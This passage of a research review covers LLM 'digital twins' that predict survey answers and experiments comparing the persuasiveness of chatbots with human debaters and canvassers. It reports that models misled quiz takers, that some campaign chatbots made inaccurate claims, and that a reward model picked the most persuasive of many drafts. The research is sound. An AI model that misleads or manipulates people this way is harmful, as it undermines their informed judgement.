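The combined twins, which draw on two hours of conversation, matched about 12 more answers in every 100 than twins built from demographics. Only 20 points separate the score from always guessing the most common answer and the score for people's own consistency. Demographics cover one of those points and the combined twins cover more than 13, so by this measure the combined twins achieve about two-thirds of the possible improvement over knowing nothing about the person.

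Much of the improvement seems to come from a small number of facts. Even after the researchers removed the overlapping questions, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with bullet points, which removed the person's way of speaking, gave an accuracy of 68.7%.

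Interviews didn't help predict choices in the economic games, in which people decided how much money to share, risk or contribute. No twin beat the prediction that everyone would make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. Simulated respondents had similar trouble predicting actions in the climate experiment described in the previous section.

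Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They collected the data and did the first analyses before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Twins as funhouse mirrors

Twins can also be built from questionnaires instead of interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions over four sessions totalling almost two and a half hours. The questions cover topics including personality, reasoning and spending. In the first tests, twins built from these answers were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. But the tests didn't compare these twins with ones built from demographics alone.

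Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made that comparison. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin, running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions as its human original. For each answer, the researchers calculated

accuracy = 1 − (difference between the person's answer and the twin's ÷ range of the scale).

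If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This measure is generous, since even random answers averaged 0.629. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, one given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the full twin, which also had hundreds of the person's other answers, scored 0.748. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

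The twins do slightly better on correlation, which measures whether people who score higher than others have twins who also score higher. The average correlation was 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with the full data, and even the higher figure accounts for under 4% of the variation between people. Correlation can improve without accuracy because twins can rank people correctly without matching their actual scores. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. With demographics alone, both twins might answer 3. With the full data, they might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is no closer to their actual answers.

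The researchers describe five distortions in the twins' answers:

1. Insufficient individuation. The answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the real people.

2. Stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closer still to those of twins built from demographics alone.

3. Representation bias. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views.

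4. Ideological bias. The twins expressed more trust in other people than their originals did, and more acceptance of algorithms that screen job applicants.

5. Hyper-rationality. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to display knowledge that the people lacked. They also failed to reproduce some common biases in people's choices.

People tend to stick with whichever option is already selected on a form. In one of the studies on biases, the twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because descriptions of the classic experiment were in the model's training data. Testing the twins only on famous experiments would have made them seem more human than they are.

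Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or the behaviour-trained model Centaur didn't solve these problems. The best version Peng and colleagues found had an average correlation of 0.232.

Park and colleagues later checked for the same distortions in their own twins. Those built from demographics behaved as Peng and colleagues had described, matching a model with no personal data on 75% of answers and the real person on 61%. After the interviews and survey answers were added, the twins matched the model on 64% of answers and the person on 73%. They also agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction, by 3.6 percentage points, but were no less hyper-rational in the economic games.

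### Which questions a twin can answer

Better models don't seem to explain why personal data helped so much more in Park and colleagues' study. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 made their twins about 4 points more accurate on the General Social Survey, but twins built from demographics improved almost as much as those with full data.

The difference in questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey asks about religion, politics, family and work, which people talk about when they describe their lives. Peng and colleagues asked for reactions to new situations, and few people's earlier answers would show how they feel about something like a particular hiring algorithm.

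Results for single questions fit this explanation. In the earlier analysis with GPT-4o, the correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.84 for political views and 0.75 for attendance at religious services, but only 0.24 for whether most people can be trusted and 0.17 for whether the government spends too much or too little on space exploration. These results also show why a high match rate can mislead. On whether a police officer may hit someone for using obscene language, the twins matched 94% of people's answers, but the correlation was about zero because nearly everyone gave the same answer and the twins couldn't pick out those who didn't.

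Kinzinger and Hartmann tested twins on another kind of familiar question, using data from a long-running German household panel. They built twins of 500 people from answers given in 2023 and withheld 183 questions for testing. On the measure Peng and colleagues used, the highest accuracy was 78.8%. The highest average correlation was 0.59, about three times that of the funhouse-mirror study. These were the best results from 60 combinations of model and method, so they slightly overstate how well the approach works. The withheld questions also came from the same survey, and knowing someone's answers about their job and household makes it much easier to predict their answers to other questions about their circumstances.

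Kinzinger and Hartmann also examined how much of this information a twin needs. They ranked the questions by how evenly people's answers were spread, since a question that everyone answers alike doesn't help distinguish one person from another. Most of the benefit came from the top three-quarters of the questions. The model did better with the original questions and answers than with a written summary of the person.

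A summary can work better, however, if it contains only what matters for the task. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) predicted whether people in the Twin-2K-500 dataset would say they'd buy a product at a given price, such as a 30-pack of Capri Sun for $9.43. With a person's full survey history, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, was right about 57% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The researchers then had a language model search the histories for traits that improved predictions. It chose two, restraint in spending and a preference for distinctive brands, and measured them with just seven of the survey questions. With only these, the same small model was right about 62% of the time. When asked again, people repeated their own answers 85% of the time. The test covered only 30 people and 20 products, but it suggests that a model can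 miss the useful facts in a long history.

The criticism that models capture only averages therefore holds for some questions but not others. A twin can do much better than a guess from demographics on questions about someone's circumstances, religion or politics, if the person has talked about related things. Current twins add little or nothing to that guess for purchases, choices with money at stake and reactions to unfamiliar situations, which are the predictions advertisers and campaigners would most like to have. A later section covers the separate question of whether personal data makes a message more persuasive.

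### When a twin can replace a human answer

Researchers hope that digital twins will let them interview fewer people. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use the term "statistical substitutability" for the extent to which twins make this possible. A twin has this property for a particular quantity, such as average support for a policy, if researchers can use its predictions to estimate that quantity from fewer human answers without losing precision or introducing bias.

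Twins' answers can resemble people's answers overall without helping to predict what a particular person would say. If a researcher shuffled the twins' answers so that each person got someone else's twin, the average and the spread would stay the same, but the answers would no longer contain any information about individuals, so they couldn't help to fill in a missing person's answers. Conversely, twins whose answers are all 10 points too high could be very useful, because the calibration described in the previous section would remove the error.

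The possible saving depends on *r*, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's. If a researcher surveys *n* people, has a very large number of twins of other people from the same population, and gives the twins' answers the best possible weight, the combined estimate is about as precise as a survey of

*n* ÷ (1 − *r*²) people.

With 200 people and a correlation of 0.2, as in the funhouse-mirror study, the result is equivalent to surveying about 208 people. With the German panel's correlation of 0.59, it is equivalent to surveying about 307. Twins that are only slightly informative therefore barely reduce the number of people a researcher needs to survey, however many twins the researcher runs.

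Wang and colleagues tested this by reconstructing 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data. The digital twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. The researchers then tried a study of what Democrats and Republicans think the other side believes about them, which should have been easier because a person's party bears directly on the answer. Newer models and fuller descriptions improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed. Small human samples also often failed to give a stable gain in precision.

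Collecting the data for a twin costs money. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. They recommend the method when researchers will reuse the twins for many purposes, on subjects the interview covers. An interview about fashion, for example, would be a waste of money for a study of exercise.

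## How far do models change minds, for how long, and do people do it better?

A model may be persuasive even if it predicts individuals' reactions poorly. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well models persuade conspiracy theorists, voters and people with opinions about public policy, and have compared them with increasingly skilled human persuaders.

### Evidence from older models

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. The theories ranged from faked moon landings to claims about vaccines. The conversations weakened these beliefs for at least two months. This was a demanding test if, as Mercier argues, people with false beliefs tend to be stubborn rather than credulous.

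*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a later experiment in which a chatbot's arguments also reduced belief in conspiracy theories when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This makes it unlikely that participants had simply deferred to a machine they thought was objective. Language models have also convinced people to believe conspiracy theories, according to a 2026 preprint by Costello and others that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

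These results don't show that models persuade better than people do. The first comparisons with people mostly used single written messages. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected messages from professional political consultants on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. In an experiment with 4,955 Americans, GPT-4's messages moved opinions two to three points further on a 100-point scale than the consultants' did. This advantage came from right-leaning messages, such as arguments against vaccine mandates, while GPT-4 did about as well as the consultants on left-leaning ones.

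*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the seven studies available by May 2025 that met its criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between models and people. The average difference was *g* = 0.02 in the models' favour, where *g* is the difference in standard deviations with a small correction for sample size. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

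The comparisons differed far more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues suggest that the model, the subject and the format all mattered. Models did better relative to people in conversations than with single messages, and better on health than on politics. Together, the three factors accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. But an analysis that fits five effects to 12 numbers will explain a lot of the variation even if the effects are not real, as the researchers acknowledge. The analysis also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

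The average is now largely out of date. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly half the participants came from one study of chatbots and campaign advertisements, and a later study by some of the same researchers found a different result with newer models.

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid people to answer ten quiz questions correctly while a partner in a chat window argued for one of the two possible answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers chose that answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a person did.

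Claude was better than human persuaders at both helping and misleading quiz-takers. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. This rose to 82% when Claude argued for the correct answer and 78% when a person did, and fell to 55% when Claude argued for a wrong answer and 62% when a person did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over human persuaders, although it was also better at misleading quiz-takers.

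Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last, while the humans stayed equally effective. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers saw through one such attempt, staying at least 80% confident of the correct answer, they followed Claude 60% of the time instead of 73%. Seeing through a human persuader's attempt didn't change how often they followed that persuader.

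This looks like the vigilance that Mercier describes. But the researchers had warned quiz takers that their partner might not be helpful, and people who know the answer to a trivia question can be sure that someone is misleading them, which is rarely possible in an argument about politics.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voting choices, which matter more to people than the answer to a quiz question. They randomly assigned voters to a text conversation with a chatbot that supported one of two leading candidates, and asked about their preferences before and after. According to Waldron, the participants were more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election, and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 presidential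 election. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI and, according to Nature Asia (2025), that it would try to persuade them.

The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, about four times the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points, which Rand, one of the study's senior authors, called "shockingly large". American voters may have moved less because they already knew a lot about the candidates, particularly Trump. If so, the result supports Simon's argument that settled opinions are hard to shift.

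A few points on such a scale may not matter. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025), one referee pointed out that a voter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. Participants' answers about how they would vote that day are more informative:

| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Increase in the share who would vote for that candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 |
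| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures compare people who talked to rival chatbots, so they combine the effects of both. The chatbot supporting Harris gained her 2.1 points compared with participants' earlier answers, and the one supporting Mark Carney gained him 5.0.

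Some of the American effect came from mobilising supporters. Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher after talking to the chatbot that agreed with them, and Harris supporters 2.4 points higher. At least half of each group had already rated their likelihood at 100%, which limited how far the averages could rise.

The chatbots relied heavily on factual claims. In Canada, the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre gained him 7.2 points with its standard instructions, but only 2.5 when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones.

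A referee summarising an earlier version of the American results wrote that about a third of the initial effect remained more than a month later. The referee shared Tadepalli's concern about volunteers and objected that the researchers had not measured real behaviour, such as turnout.

### Conversations and campaign advertisements

That study's comparison with advertisements relies on experiments with other people in other years. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested chatbots and an advertisement in the same experiment. The issue was whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing in favour, others talked to one of four chatbots making the same case, and a control group watched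 an unrelated video.

The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. A similar comparison on the minimum wage failed because the human video appeared as a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used the effect of an advertisement from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. This weaker comparison gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots.

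These points are not comparable with those on a 100-point scale of opinion, because a move from neutral to mild agreement counts in full but a move from strong to mild opposition does not count at all. The chatbots also had much more time than the one-minute video advertisement. They wrote about 614 words in a typical conversation, at least four times as many as a person could speak in a minute. The advertisement may have been more persuasive per minute of a voter's attention.

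A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models and had them argue against whatever the participant believed. It had no human comparison. Together, the two experiments covered seven models and 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, but the differences between models were fairly small. On the tuition question, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 points and Grok 4 by 18.8. In the first experiment, no chatbot refused to argue its assigned side.

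The researchers also told the models to persuade by giving information, which had worked best in the 2025 study of persuasive methods by Hackenburg and others. This instruction made little difference to three of the four models in the first experiment, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

### Five groups of human persuaders

A video cannot respond to a viewer's objections, so outperforming one is an easy test for a chatbot. The most demanding comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues. It reports four preregistered experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

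In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy proposals. The system then matched them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. After exchanging typed messages with the persuader, typically for 14 minutes, participants rated the proposal again. A control group talked to ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

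The human persuaders came from five groups:

1. Random laypeople were ordinary members of an online research panel.

2. Selected laypeople were among the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

3. Elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions.

4. Coached elite debaters were 43 of the same people, who returned after practising against the AI.

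5. Professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, and all the other persuaders had to argue for the same ones. The four best persuaders in every group except the random laypeople won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation, which would reach £15 if they were as persuasive as the AI.

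| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours' research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | 16 hours' research, 7 hours' practice, coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
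| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. People clearly differ in how persuasive they are, since the debaters moved opinions almost twice as far as random laypeople did. Experience alone seems to have helped less than one might expect, because the canvassers did no better than the winners of an amateur tournament.

Some individuals could be far more persuasive than the average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The most persuasive was a coached debater, with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average, because a persuader can score high by chance if their listeners happen to be receptive. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's,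 fewer than chance alone would produce if every persuader had equalled the AI.

The AI's lead held on all ten proposals and was largest among people who initially opposed them. Of these people, 48% supported the proposal after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to members of the various human groups. However, these were opinions about policies, not loyalties to a party or candidate.

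### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Persuaders might learn from the AI systems that beat them, as strong chess players have learned from the programs that beat them. The researchers gave the returning debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point.

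The debaters learned to imitate the AI. Their messages became 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. But this raised their effect by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The table's figure of 4.6 for uncoached debaters compares them with the AI's results from all three experiments. Compared with the AI in their own experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it.

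The researchers also tried handicapping the AI. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, whereas the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. In a new condition, the system delayed the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and limited their length. Models did not reliably keep to a requested length, so the researchers changed the request every day to

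(*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*) words,

where *E* is the debaters' average, *p* is the share of the conversations already collected, and *M* is the model's average so far. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 halfway through. The new request would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words, which would bring the final average down to 51.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one.

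The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Participants enjoyed talking to the restricted AI less, which might mean that long delays reduced persuasion by making the conversation tedious. But their ratings of its arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far as their ratings of enjoyment. They also found the restricted AI more human-like, but this did not make up for it saying less.

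### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI won by making more claims. An automated system extracted the fact-checkable claims from the conversations and checked them against the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The calculation used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 3 claims to 6 counts as much as going from 18 to 36. A fit this close is easier to get with 13 averages than with individual conversations, because averaging removes most of the differences between listeners. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

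The debaters' results suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. An increase of 54% amounted to 1.6 claims, so the coached debaters must have made only four or five per conversation. Yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made about 12. Their claims seem to have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because the debaters chose better ones or answered the listener's objections more directly.

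In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. These are only associations, because the researchers did not randomly vary how accurate the persuaders were. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

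This seems to conflict with the quiz, where people became wary of a model that had tried to mislead them. Listeners' prior knowledge probably explains the difference. A quiz taker who is sure of the answer can recognise a false claim, but few people know enough about a policy proposal to do so. Consistent with this, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

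### Real money

The fourth experiment measured actions instead of opinions. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm, or to a chatbot about something unrelated. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

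Members of the same team had found in an earlier study that conversations dense with information were less effective at prompting political action, such as signing petitions. They therefore told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on this and on the six other techniques the researchers asked about, such as helping people form a definite plan to give. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may have rated their partner highly on everything.

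The experiment is evidence that AI can change behaviour as well as opinions, but the sums were very small, and participants had been given the money only a few minutes earlier. The firm's real donors had given an average of about £36 each, from their own money.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people, about two-thirds of the total, rated the proposals again. For most of them, about ten months had passed.

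The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points does not establish that its effects last longer. The human estimate is uncertain enough that human persuaders may have kept up to a quarter of their original effect, compared with about 15% for the AI.

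An effect of 1.9 points is small for a 14-minute conversation, but if a single conversation still has any effect after ten months, participants cannot merely have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Waldron compares this with a presidential campaign advertisement, which moves people by only about one point right after they see it, though opinions on candidates are probably harder to shift than opinions on policies.

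The decline also seems to slow down. About a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking by two-thirds every month, nothing measurable would be left after ten months. The studies covered different subjects, so this is only suggestive, but it fits a pattern in which people quickly forget most of what they heard and remember a little.

The effect on donations, by contrast, did not seem to last. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and another chance to donate. Neither the earlier conversations with the AI nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave, and the difference between the two was 1.4 pence, well within the range of chance.

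How long the effect of one conversation lasts matters less if the same person talks to a chatbot every day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. In Liu's quiz, the models became less persuasive within ten questions, which is one reason to doubt that they do, but the models were often arguing for answers that people could recognise as wrong.

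### Persuaders and settings that remain untested

Tadepalli's objection applies to all these experiments, because the participants were volunteers, most of them paid. This is a bigger problem for estimates of how far the AI changes minds than for its lead over human persuaders, because the humans had the same willing audience.

Typed conversation also favours the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues stopped participants from copying and pasting, to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and persuaders could not begin a message until their partner had replied. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared answer. The test that slowed the AI down suggests that such restrictions may account for part of its lead.

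People might be more persuasive face to face, where rapport and standing matter more. Two recent studies give this idea limited support. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and the other found that adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. But neither study tested persuasion in person.

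The experts tested were also only debaters and charity canvassers. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians have not yet faced the AI under these conditions. A more important omission may be people who have no professional skill in persuasion but whom the listener knows. Every human persuader was a stranger to the listener, whereas people often take advice from a friend, a relative or their own doctor. Text messages from friends can be unusually effective at getting people to vote, and the AI's lead of four to eight points over strangers is weak evidence of how it would compare with someone the listener has trusted for years.

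## What makes a model persuasive: knowledge of the person or quantity of argument?

A friend has two advantages over a stranger in persuading someone: the friend is trusted and knows what that person cares about. If such knowledge is a large part of persuasion, giving a model facts about the person it is talking to should make it much more persuasive. Those facts should matter little if models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of arguments.

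Hackenburg and colleagues measured both effects in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three experiments in which UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The paper counts 76,977 participants, but these were 42,357 individuals, many of whom took part more than once. The models argued for 707 positions, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public, or reaching net zero by 2050 even if food and fuel cost more.

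Chance decided which model a participant met, whether the model had extra training in persuasion, which of eight sets of instructions it followed and whether it received personal information. The researchers could therefore estimate what each change added to the average shift in opinion on a 100-point scale:

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.9 |
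| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times more computation in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's later post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Reward model choosing the replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | 7.3 | 0.3, not significant |
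| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

### Conversations and written messages

Conversations shifted people's opinions about 50% more than 200-word written messages did. But a participant who chatted for nine minutes also read far more than 200 words, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the exchange and how much from the extra text.

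The advantage of conversation over a written message also faded. A month later, the researchers asked participants in the first experiment for their opinions again. Among those who came back, the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of the written message from 6.1 to 3.0. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a remaining difference of about a point, but they don't support the idea that people who argue back end up more deeply convinced than people who only read.

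### Larger models and better-trained ones

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers turned ten open models into chatbots by training them on the same 100,000 conversations. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, shifted opinions by 1.2 points. The largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, shifted them by 8.7 points. Its original training had used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest model's.

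Across all the models, including commercial ones, the relationship was roughly

gain in points = 1.6 × log₁₀(how many times more computation).

A hundredfold increase would therefore add 3.2 points, and each further point requires about four times as much computation as the last. If this pattern holds, larger models will become more persuasive, but slowly and at great expense.

Among commercial models alone, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which probably used around five and twelve times as much computation. The difference between the two GPT-4o versions presumably comes from post-training, but OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training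 made the model more persuasive. OpenAI may not have been trying to make it more persuasive.

These models are now old, and newer ones moved opinions by about 13 points in the contest with debaters and canvassers described in the previous section. Those conversations were longer and covered only ten issues, so we can't tell from the two sets of results how much more persuasive models have become.

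### How a reward model chooses what to say

A prediction of someone's reaction becomes influence when a system uses it to decide what to say next. Hackenburg and colleagues trained and used the reward model mentioned earlier in four steps:

1. They took the persuasive conversations from their first experiment, along with each person's opinion before and after.

2. They cut each conversation into partial ones, containing the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. The reward model could then learn to judge a conversation that was still in progress.

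3. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also had to predict the person's next message, whether the person had marked the latest reply as compelling, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks were there to stop it from memorising quirks of the training data.

4. At each turn of a new conversation, the reward model scored the persuading model's drafts, 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

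How much this helps depends on the drafts as well as the predictions. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing one reply is

gain = *m* × *ρ* × *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, *ρ* is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and *m* depends on the number of drafts. It is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. With *σ* at 1 point and *ρ* at 0.4, choosing among 12 drafts gains 0.65 points, and choosing among 20 gains 0.75. More drafts therefore help only a little. If the drafts are all equally good, as in the earlier example of twelve replies worth 5 points each, *σ* is zero and even perfect predictions gain nothing.

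The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models but only 0.6 to the commercial ones. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. It chose only among drafts written under the same instructions, and the researchers think it might do better if it could switch between strategies.

With a reward model, the small Llama-3.1-8B was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper warns that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems this way, perhaps even on a laptop. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's servers and scored a dozen drafts at every turn. The experiment shows that a small model can write persuasive replies when a much larger one selects from its drafts. It doesn't show whether a small reward model would select as well, which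 greatly affects who could use the method.

### Facts work better than listening

One of the eight sets of instructions told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The others specified methods. In "moral reframing", for example, the model connects the issue to the listener's moral values, and in "deep canvassing" it first draws out the listener's views and shows that it has understood them. Other instructions called for stories, evidence that similar people agree, or parliamentary debate techniques, and one let the model mix all the methods.

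The most effective instructions told the model to supply facts and evidence, especially ones the listener was unlikely to know. They produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which require the most attention to the individual, did worse than the simple instruction. The result applies to these methods when models use them. Listeners may not believe that a machine understands them, and a model that spends the first few turns asking questions has less time to argue.

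Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Models tended to be more persuasive under instructions that led them to make more claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation between number of claims and persuasiveness was 0.77 across the eight sets of instructions, but with so few sets, the true figure could lie almost anywhere between 0.1 and 1.

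The number of claims can't fully explain the reward model's effect. The reward model led the open models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points the reward model added. The rest could have come from, for example, better claims or better timing.

It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't distinguish between. Each claim may add a little to the effect, people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing.

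If the last explanation is right, a persuader can make up for not knowing the listener by offering more arguments. Suppose each argument has a one in ten chance of being the kind that moves a given person. A persuader who knows the person well needs only one argument, while one who knows nothing about them has a 65% chance of including a suitable one among ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a 93% chance among 25. A model can write 25 arguments in a few seconds, so it would gain little from getting to know the listener first.

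### More claims, more of them false

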